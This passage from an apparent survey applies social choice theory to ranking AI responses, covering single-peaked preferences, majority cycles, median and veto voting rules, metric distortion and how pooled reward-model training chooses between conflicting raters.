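Only 16 of the 120 rankings of five responses fit a given axis, because a rater's last choice must be one of the two ends, the next-to-last must be one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one response is left. There are two options at each of $m-1$ steps, so $2^{m-1}$ rankings of $m$ responses fit the axis.

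The analyst usually chooses the axis after seeing the rankings, which makes a fit easier. Suppose $n$ raters each rank three responses at random. The chance that nobody ranks a particular response last is $(2/3)^n$. Adding this up for the three responses counts some cases twice, namely those in which everyone ranks the same response last, so the chance that at least one axis fits everybody is

$$3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n-3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^n .$$

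Lackner and Lackner derive counts that give this formula, an exact one for four responses, and an upper limit for larger sets.

| Random raters | Three responses | Four responses | Five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 36% | at most 14% |
| 5 | 38% | 5% | at most 0.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.02% | at most 0.00001% |

An analyst learns almost nothing from finding an axis that fits three raters' rankings of three responses, because such a fit could easily arise by chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation when one axis fits ten raters' rankings of five responses.

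The share $S$ also needs a baseline. List and colleagues note that it cannot fall below 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five, provided nobody reports a tie. Small groups exceed these minimums by chance. For ten raters who rank three responses at random, $S$ averages about 81%, so a finding that eight out of ten raters share an axis could be due to chance alone.

An $S$ above chance doesn't establish that raters share an axis in any interesting sense. If everyone has the same ranking, that ranking can serve as the axis and $S$ is 100%. Lackner and Lackner show that single-peakedness also becomes likely when rankings scatter closely enough around one reference ranking. To support a claim that AI responses have a shared axis, $S$ therefore has to be higher than both random rankings and the sceptic's model of one shared ranking plus errors would produce.

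### Adding dimensions

When no axis fits every rater, analysts may use a plane. For the car-ban answers, they could place A at (−1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (1, 0), where the first coordinate is the answer's stance and the second is how much it hedges. The table gives squared distances from three ideal points.

| Rater | Ideal point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
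| 2 | (0.3, 1) | 2.69 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| 3 | (0.2, −1) | 2.44 | 4.04 | 1.64 |

With two dimensions, distance now explains every rater's ranking. A plane can fit any rankings of three responses, so this fit is not evidence for the interpretation of the second dimension, even though that interpretation is sensible.

With four responses in fixed positions, ideal points on a line can produce at most 7 of the 24 rankings. In a plane they can produce 18, and in three dimensions all 24. These figures come from the recursion that Jamieson and Nowak used. Zeitlin and Coupette cite Bogomolnaia and Laslier's proof that $n$ raters' rankings of $m$ responses always fit in a space whose number of dimensions is the smaller of $n$ and $m-1$. Four dimensions are therefore enough for five responses, however many people rank them.

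One construction behind this result gives each rater a private dimension. Rater $i$ is far out along dimension $i$, and each response's coordinate on that dimension is minus its place in rater $i$'s ranking. If the raters are far enough out, the order of each rater's distances to the responses depends only on the private coordinate, so the map reproduces every ranking. Such a map only restates the data, since it contains nothing that raters have in common.

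Single-peakedness also has multidimensional versions, which are weaker still. Elkind and colleagues prove that, under one definition, any rankings of up to four responses are single-peaked in two dimensions, and any rankings of up to 16 are single-peaked in three. A claim that raters' preferences are single-peaked "in a few dimensions" can therefore be disproved only with rankings of many responses.

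### What changes when a model writes the options

The theory of single-peakedness was developed for committees and elections, where the options are fixed before anyone ranks them, but a language model can always write another response. Removing a response never destroys single-peakedness, but adding one can, so rankings that pass the test on five responses may fail it when a sixth is added. The requirement also becomes stricter as the set grows. For a given axis, 13% of all possible rankings of five responses are single-peaked, compared with only 0.014% of rankings of ten.

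A developer could deliberately create a set of responses that doesn't fit one axis by asking the model for a clearer version of a moderate response and showing both versions to raters with opposite views. If raters on both sides prefer the clearer version but still rank both versions between the two extreme responses, their rankings form the pattern that Ballester and Haeringer identified. Single-peakedness is therefore almost certainly false as a claim about everything a model could write. A narrower claim might hold, for instance that equally good responses to a given prompt lie close to an axis.

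Developers could avoid the difficulty by asking each rater for an ideal length or level of technicality, which makes the data single-peaked by design. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) calls the merits of requiring single-peaked reports debatable, because people whose preferences have another shape would have to misreport them. For example, a rater who prefers either a one-line answer or a full essay to anything in between could not report that preference.

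The axis may also change with the prompt. Responses to the question about cars differ mainly in stance, while explanations of a tax form differ mainly in length and detail. Each prompt could have an axis that fits every rater, yet a rater's position on one axis might not predict their position on another. Single-peakedness would then hold for each prompt separately, but it would not help a spatial model predict choices on a new prompt.

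Some systems write the options for a particular group of raters. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses a language model to write statements that represent participants' opinions. The model summarises what each participant wrote, then rates how far each participant agrees with 50 points sampled from the summaries. An algorithm uses these ratings to find a cluster of like-minded people, and the model writes a statement for them. Different participants would lead to different statements, and possibly to a different axis. The researchers first tried a single request to the model, but the statements did not vary enough with the number of participants they were meant to satisfy. Similarly, a model asked for a response at a particular place on an axis may not produce one there.

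Raters should be asked whether a response is in the middle of an axis, because the text nearest the midpoint between two opposed responses in an embedding may not seem moderate to anyone. The embeddings that Blair and colleagues tested often placed an opinion next to its opposite when the wording was similar. The text nearest the midpoint between "ban cars" and "don't ban cars" could therefore be another one-sided answer with similar wording rather than a compromise.

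Samples from one model may also be too alike to spread along an axis, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues found for traditional and secular values. If all the responses share a stance, differences in quality and raters' mistakes will decide the rankings. An analyst who then finds no axis still doesn't know whether one would exist for a wider range of responses.

### Elections and deliberation

Election data suggest that a single axis is usually too simple. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) found that voters' preferences in two sets of election data were far from single-peaked on any single axis, but nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. The one-axis result is more informative, because two dimensions can fit a wide range of preferences when there are few candidates.

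Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered a much larger collection of 7,582 "elections". Most of the structural measures they computed, including distance from single-peakedness, were large. But the voters are mostly not people expressing a preference. In one dataset each vote is a weekly ranking of tennis players, in another a day's most popular songs, and in a third an indicator of the quality of life in different cities. These data show that rankings from many sources lack a common axis, but they provide little evidence about what raters do when they read text.

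Majority circles are rarer. Elkind and colleagues cite several empirical studies that found few of them in real elections, and Boehmer and Schaar report that most of their elections have an option that beats every other one by majority. Together with the findings of Sui and colleagues, this means a group can have a clear majority favourite without anything close to a shared axis. So finding no majority circles among raters doesn't show that their preferences are single-peaked.

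People may also come to share an axis by talking to each other. List and colleagues tested this by comparing $S$ before and after the discussions in Deliberative Polls. In these polls, organisers interview a random sample of the public, bring them together for a weekend of discussion, and interview them again. Participants meet in small groups to discuss policy options and prepare questions for experts.

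Proximity to single-peakedness increased, with larger increases for issues that had received less public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. Participants did not generally come to agree on which policy was best, so consensus alone does not explain the increase.

List and colleagues explain the change by *meta-agreement*, or agreement on what the choice is about. In their example, people who discuss energy may realise that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then agree on the order coal, gas, wind while disagreeing about which option is best. Participants might instead copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, which would produce an axis without much thought, but the increase was larger among people who learned more, which is some evidence against this.

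Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness and Coherent Aggregation*, challenge the received view that deliberation generally has this effect. In their computational results, rational deliberation does not always improve a group's preferences. Unlike the polls, which record what people did, these results depend on assumptions about how people revise their opinions. Both are consistent with discussion failing in some cases.

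Raters of AI responses usually work alone and judge a response soon after reading it, so they have little opportunity to reach meta-agreement. Their rankings may be further from single-peaked than those of people who have spent a weekend discussing an issue. Written guidelines could specify which quality matters and which responses have more of it, but they might also prescribe what raters should prefer.

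### Rankings of AI-written statements

No published study appears to have tested whether people's rankings of AI responses are single-peaked, but suitable data may already exist. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes statements meant to win the support of a small group whose members disagree about a political question, and the members rank candidate statements. *Generative Social Choice* describes a 2022 predecessor, a language model fine-tuned to write opinions that are good compromises for a few people.

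An analyst could compute $S$ for each group's rankings in such data, but small groups often fit an axis by chance, as the table of random raters shows. The candidates are also all attempts at a compromise, so they may differ more in writing quality than in stance. A high $S$ could then mean only that the group agrees on which statement is best.

The smaller abortion survey that Blair and colleagues used looks more promising, because all 100 participants rated the same five AI-written statements. A random ranking fits a given axis 13% of the time, so a much higher share among 100 people would be easy to recognise. Many participants will have given two statements the same rating, but an algorithm can handle such ties efficiently. One survey on one subject could not settle the question for AI responses in general, and people may already have an axis in mind when they think about abortion.

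Community Alignment's shared sets of responses could show whether raters share an axis, but only if each person's choices within a set establish more than which response they liked best. PRISM is less suitable because its participants rarely judged the same responses.

### Several orderings in one AI rater

Developers increasingly use language models as raters in place of people, and even a single model can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between items from four lists. The items were jokes, people in traffic dilemmas, US cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life, rather than AI responses.

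The usual assumption is that a model has one ranking and makes independent errors. Under that assumption, if the model picks $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time, it must pick $i$ over $k$ at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than errors could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt's wording and the order of the two items fixed.

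They then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each choice, the mixture draws one ordering at random and applies a Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores, allowing for some random answers. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did. The improvement was largest for the traffic dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

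Several orderings don't always reflect several sets of values, since they also appear for questions with correct answers, such as half-lives. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual cases to persistent confusion about particular items; one model, for example, placed Denver third among US cities in some of its orderings and forty-first in another. They also acknowledge that errors correlated between items could look like several orderings.

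One of their examples is relevant to whether a model's orderings share an axis, though they did not ask that question. In the traffic dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. If each choice follows one of several orderings without error, this is a majority circle among the orderings, so by the earlier argument they cannot all be single-peaked on one axis. A spatial model then could not explain this AI rater's inconsistency about these three people by letting its ideal point move along a line.

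Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human choices in the same dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represents a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, roughly reverses this and favors protecting people of high status. Opposed rankings can share an axis, because a ranking and its exact reverse are both single-peaked when the ranking itself serves as the axis. Whether the human orderings share one would depend on how close the reversal is to exact, and on a third component with the remaining 15%.

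### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test could be fairly small. Take ten prompts, half of them requests for an explanation and half of them contested questions, and prepare three sets of five responses for each:

- versions of one response that researchers have edited to differ only in length or stance, with accuracy and clarity held as constant as possible;
- five ordinary samples from one language model;
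- five responses from the same model after a request for diverse answers.

For the contested questions, the edited set should include a hedged answer. A separate trial could add a conditional answer like D, to see whether raters on both sides prefer it to the hedge. One hundred people would rank all five responses in each of the 30 sets, and rank a few sets twice so the experimenters can measure how consistent their rankings are.

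To avoid choosing an axis that fits by luck, the analyst would use half of the raters to find the best axis for each set, then count how many of the other 50 fit it. About 7 would fit if raters ranked at random, compared with about 40 if they had the ideal length and error rate in the earlier calculation.

But 50 raters who all had that same ideal length would also give a count of about 40, so the count alone cannot distinguish a shared axis from a shared ranking. The rankings of raters whose favourite is at either end of the axis can. Of the 16 single-peaked rankings of five responses, only one begins with the response at a given end, while six begin with the one in the middle. If everyone wants about 150 words, a few raters will still put the 50-word answer first by mistake, but only about 34% of them will rank the other answers from shortest to longest, compared with about 95% of raters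 whose ideal length is 50 words.

Comparing the three sets would also help explain why an axis fails to fit. If the edited responses fit an axis and the ordinary samples don't, raters share an order for that quality, but the model's usual output varies too much in other ways, or too little in this one, for that order to decide the rankings. If even the edited responses don't fit, the problem is more basic, because raters don't agree on which responses lie between which others. Comparing each rater's choices across the ten prompts would show whether a rater who prefers the short end on one prompt also prefers it on the others, as a model with a single ideal point per rater requires.

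## Choosing one response for many raters

When one model serves everyone, its developer must choose one response even though raters disagree. This is much easier when the responses lie on a shared axis and every rater's preference is single-peaked along it, because the median rater's favourite then beats every other response in a majority vote.

### The median on one axis

Suppose five raters' favourite lengths are 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, with a median of 200. The raters who favour 50, 100 and 200 words all prefer a 200-word answer to any longer one, because the longer answer is further down the falling side of their curves. The raters who favour 200, 400 and 800 words likewise prefer it to any shorter one. Each group contains three of the five raters, so the 200-word answer wins a majority vote against any other length. This argument works for any odd number of raters and is the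 idea behind Black's 1948 theorem, which Vlek summarises. With an even number, there may be two median favourites. Weymark (2011) notes in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Black let one person break the tie.

In one dimension, the result also holds when responses differ in quality, because the raters' preferences are still single-crossing. If the median rater prefers one response to another, so does everyone on at least one side of that rater, and together they form a majority.

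Raters also have no reason to lie about their ideal lengths if the developer serves the median of their reports. With these five raters, the one who wants 400 words gets 200. Reporting any length above 200 changes nothing, and reporting a length below 200 can only make the answer shorter, which this rater likes even less. Raters can gain by lying if the developer serves the mean instead. On the earlier line, where each doubling of length is one step, the five ideals are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their mean is 2. The rater at 3 could claim to be at 8, or 12,800 words, and pull the mean to exactly 3.

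*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) considers rules that use only the raters' reported peaks, treat all raters alike and never choose a response when everyone prefers another. Among these, the rules under which no rater can gain by misreporting are exactly those that add $n-1$ fixed ballots to the $n$ raters' own and take the median of the whole set. With five raters and responses ordered by length, two fixed ballots at each end give the ordinary median. Three at the short end and one at the long end give the second-shortest favourite, so a developer can favour brevity without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

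The proof starts with one rater and holds everyone else's reports fixed. By changing their report, this rater can move the chosen response within a range. Honest reporting is always best for this rater only if the rule picks the response in that range nearest their peak, which is the median of the peak and the two ends of the range. Extending the argument to all raters gives a median of their peaks and some constants. The constants are the responses the rule picks when some raters report one extreme and the rest report the other.

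Protection against lying matters most when raters have a stake in the outcome, as volunteers on Community Notes do. A paid rater who will never use the model has less reason to lie. Moulin's rules also require raters to report their peaks, but most AI preference data consist of comparisons.

### Why a second dimension causes trouble

If three raters sit at the corners of a triangle, each prefers closer responses, and a model can write a response at any point in the plane, then every response loses a majority vote to some other response. No point is on all three lines through pairs of corners, so any response is off at least one of them. Moving the response straight towards that line brings it closer to both raters on the line, so two of the three raters prefer the new response.

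Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of raters who all have different ideal points, a response can be unbeatable only if it is at one rater's ideal point and the other raters' ideal points pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. A small change in one rater's ideal point can break this balance.

In 1976, Richard McKelvey proved that when there is no majority winner, a chain of majority votes can lead from any response to any other. The table gives the squared distances between three raters and four responses.

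| Response | Position | Rater at (0, 0) | Rater at (12, 0) | Rater at (0, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (4, 4) | 32 | 80 | 80 |
| X | (7, 7) | 98 | 74 | 74 |
| Y | (−6, 7) | 85 | 373 | 61 |
| Z | (−6, −6) | 72 | 360 | 360 |

Two of the three raters prefer X to W, two prefer Y to X, and two prefer Z to Y. But all three prefer W to Z. A developer who updated a model through a series of majority votes, each between the current response and a new one, could end up with a response that all three raters like less than the original.

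Both theorems allow responses anywhere in the space, but a short list of responses may still have a majority winner, as most of the elections that Boehmer and Schaar collected do. A response is also harder to defeat if an alternative needs more than a simple majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. These conditions broadly exclude electorates split into separate camps, so they would not cover the questions on which raters disagree most.

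### What distances alone guarantee

Without a majority winner, a developer can still aim for a response that is never much worse than the best one. *Metric distortion* measures how far a voting rule can fall short of the best response. Raters and responses have positions in some unknown space, and a response is worse for a rater the farther away it is. The voting rule uses only the raters' rankings. Its distortion is the largest possible ratio of the raters' average distance from the response it chooses to their average distance from the best available response, over all rankings and all spaces that could have produced them.

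No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, recall the standard proof, which needs only two raters and two responses. One rater prefers A and the other prefers B. Suppose the rule picks A. The rater who prefers A might be almost halfway between the two responses, about one unit from each, while the other rater is exactly at B, two units from A. The total distance from the raters is then about 3 for A and 1 for B. If the rule picks B, the mirror image gives the same ratio.

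Researchers established this lower bound in 2015, and a rule called Plurality Matching reached it in 2020, according to *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023). A much simpler rule, Plurality Veto, followed in 2022. Each response starts with one point for every rater who ranks it first. The raters then take turns, each removing one point from the response they like least among those that still have points. The response that loses its last point in the final turn wins.

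*Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) states the fact behind the guarantee. The winner $w$ has points left before every veto, so no rater ever vetoes a response they prefer to $w$. Each veto also removes a point that came from some rater's first choice. We can therefore match every rater $i$ with a different rater $j$ (possibly $i$ themselves) such that $i$ likes $w$ at least as much as $j$'s first choice, $t_j$. If $o$ is the best response and $d$ is distance, then

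$$d(i,w)\le d(i,t_j)\le d(i,o)+d(o,j)+d(j,t_j)\le d(i,o)+2\,d(j,o).$$

The middle step follows from the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The last step holds because $j$ is at least as close to $t_j$ as to $o$. Summing over all raters counts every $j$ once, so the raters' total distance to $w$ is at most three times their total distance to $o$.

The three raters in the car-ban example ranked the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each answer starts with one point. If the raters vote in that order, rater 1 vetoes C, rater 2 vetoes A, and B wins. If the order is rater 2, rater 3, rater 1, C wins. The guarantee holds either way, but the choice of order is arbitrary and decides the winner. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) shows that Plurality Veto and a veto rule that Moulin published in 1981 are instances of the same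 rule.

Raters' responses can be aggregated with such a rule without fitting a map. The proof doesn't involve coordinates, an embedding or the number of dimensions, and the bound holds in every space that fits the rankings. A space with enough dimensions can reproduce any set of rankings, so rankings can't refute the assumption that some space exists. Cai, Frank and colleagues therefore present the guarantee more as a sign that a rule behaves reasonably than as a claim that a particular space is real.

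The assumption does limit how much raters lose, however. If two raters are close to one response, and one of them is also close to a second response, the other rater can't be far from the second. The size of the bound also depends on using plain distance. The ideal point models in earlier sections use squared distance, for which the triangle inequality fails. In the two-rater example, the total squared distances are 5 and 1, and the argument for Plurality Veto guarantees only that the ratio is at most 9.

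Choosing at random can improve on the guarantee of 3. In the two-rater example, a coin toss between A and B gives an expected distance from the raters of 2, compared with 1 for the best response. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) describes versions of Plurality Veto that stop after some number of vetoes and pick each response with probability proportional to its remaining points, but these still guarantee only 3. Cai, Frank and colleagues propose a rule that guarantees 2.1248, and no rule can do better than about 2.1126.

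A related result of theirs fits AI data better because it needs only the share of raters who pick each response as the best of three. From these shares, a developer can compute a lottery over responses that guarantees 7/3, or about 2.33. Rules that use only pairwise results cannot guarantee less than 3. Asking raters to choose among three responses instead of two therefore improves the guarantee, if the model can vary its response at random.

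These guarantees assume that voters choose without error. In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) keep the spatial model but let voters choose probabilistically, as real raters do. They report that familiar voting rules then compare in a way that better matches common intuitions.

### How pooled training picks a compromise

Pooled Bradley–Terry training doesn't use medians or vetoes. Suppose 60% of raters have an ideal point at +1 and 40% at −1, and the model can produce responses at −1, 0 and +1. On a contested question, these responses could be an argument for one side, a balanced answer and an argument for the other.

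With squared distance, a rater at +1 gives the three responses utilities of −4, −1 and 0. The response at +1 leads the middle one by 1, so this rater picks the middle with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. A rater at −1 gives the middle response −1 and the response at +1 −4, and so picks the middle with probability $\sigma(3)$, or 95%. The pooled share for the middle is

$$0.6\times 0.269+0.4\times 0.953=0.542 .$$

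| Comparison | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 chosen over +1 | 26.9% | 95.3% | 54.2% |
| 0 chosen over −1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 67.9% |
| +1 chosen over −1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 59.6% |

The middle response wins 54% of its comparisons with +1, even though 60% of raters prefer +1. Those raters prefer it only mildly and sometimes choose the middle response, while the minority strongly prefer the middle response and almost always choose it.

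*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* sets the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero and shows that each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. A higher score means a higher predicted rate, so the scores rank responses by how often they win against a randomly drawn alternative. This is the *Borda rule*, an eighteenth-century voting method. Here the average win rates are 61% for the middle response, 53% for +1 and 36% for −1, so the middle response gets the highest score.

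Under majority rule, choosing the middle response is a mistake, because the median rater is at +1 and the response there beats both others by 60 to 40. But the middle response is better for the worst-off rater. It is also best on average if raters' losses grow with the square of distance, since the average loss is then 1 for the middle response and 1.6 for +1. If losses grow in proportion to distance, the averages are 1 and 0.8, so the majority's favourite is also best on average. Rankings don't show whether a response twice as far away is twice as bad or four times as bad, so they can't determine which response has the highest average utility. The survey also reports an old criticism of Borda, that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones with strong supporters and strong opponents.

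Pooled training does not reliably serve any of these aims. Suppose all the utilities double, so that raters have the same tastes but choose more consistently. The middle response now wins only 47% of its comparisons with the response at +1, and training ranks +1 first, although the middle response still has the higher average utility. The ranking also depends on how many paraphrases the data contains. If the developer adds a near-copy of the response at −1, the middle response returns to first place, because it beats both copies more often than +1 does.

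The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. This requires a measure of distance between responses, but not positions for raters.

### Guarantees without a shared space

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) doesn't place raters and responses in a space. Each rater can give each response any utility from 0 to 1, and chooses between two responses by a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, where $\beta$ sets how consistently they choose the response with the higher utility. Distortion here is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves. Because this is a ratio of utilities rather than costs, its values aren't comparable with the metric distortion of 3.

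Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\beta=5$. To see why, suppose that 20% of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 80% give the special response 0 and everything else 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08. Yet it wins almost exactly half of its pooled comparisons, because an intense preference can't raise a rater's choice probability above 100%. All the responses look equally good, so a developer with many of them would probably miss the special one.

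Pooled Bradley–Terry training can do worse than this. When the tuned model can produce any response, its distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and at most the square of the expression above. The 60/40 example corresponds to $\beta=4$ when its utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training happens to find the best of the three responses there, but the upper bound on the loss is a factor of 4.3.

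In practice, developers also keep the tuned model close to the original one, which makes the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a popular response that the original model almost never produces. Training then scores the remaining two responses mainly by how often they beat the popular one. A response that a tiny minority loves can score higher than one that gives the majority a small benefit, and the loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$. The construction depends on the compared responses differing greatly from what the original model produces. It is an open question whether a similar loss can occur when the two match.

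*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this failure. It looks for a distribution of responses that no permitted alternative beats on average in the pooled comparisons, instead of fitting scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, however close to the original the tuned model has to stay. On the car-ban cycle, with the three kinds of rater equally common, it would produce each answer a third of the time. But it would not satisfy the majoritarian in the 60/40 example, because it would always choose the middle response, which beats both others in the pooled data.

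Cycles also cause a trade-off in the embedding, which Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) identify in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from responses that raters distinguish but the embedding does not. *Agreement cost* comes from pooled preferences that no single score can reproduce.

In their example, three responses beat each other in a circle, each by two to one. If the embedding gives the first and third the same position, the model must predict an even split between them. If it separates all three, the model must fit all three preferences in the circle. Score differences around a circle always add up to zero, but the log-odds of these choices add up to $3\ln 2$, or about 2.1. The 60/40 example has no majority circle, but its log-odds still add up to about −0.19, so no set of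 scores reproduces all three pooled percentages.

A richer embedding reduces the first kind of error and can expose more of the second. Dong and colleagues conclude that an embedding of intermediate size may be best, and they often find this on synthetic data and on three real preference datasets. But if the final scorer can be any function of the embedding, it need not use the extra information, so a richer embedding never worsens the best achievable fit. In the circle example, the total error is the same with both embeddings. So the intermediate optimum in the experiments probably comes from limited data or a restricted scorer as well as from the cycles. The theory assigns positions to responses but does not assume that raters have ideal points.

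### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also use several rankings instead of choosing one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a small set of reward models with weights that add up to one. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that rank one response above the other equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the 60/40 example, two models are enough. One has weight 0.6 and ranks the responses +1, 0, −1, and the other has weight 0.4 and ranks them in reverse. Any single ranking would be wrong about the share of raters by at least 40 percentage points on every pair.

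This approach doesn't require positions or a record of who made which choice. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, but there is always a set with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ and a size on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. The developer can also remove models with extreme views with a limited loss of calibration. In experiments, a step-by-step procedure that trains each new model on the remaining error produced sets with lower calibration error than the best possible single ranking.

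A calibrated set need not correspond to real groups of raters. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly on every pair if half ranked the responses B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The natural compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, but both populations produce the same pairwise data, so the developer can't use a calibrated set to determine which response lies in the middle.

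The benefit also depends on how the developer uses the models. One suggestion is to draw a model at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. This preserves variety, but in the 60/40 example it gives an average squared distance of 1.92, which is worse than always serving the middle response or always serving +1. Showing users several answers, or letting them pick the model that suits them, could reduce the distance to zero. If the developer has to guess which model suits a user, the guess depends on the individual differences that were hard to estimate from PRISM and Community Alignment.
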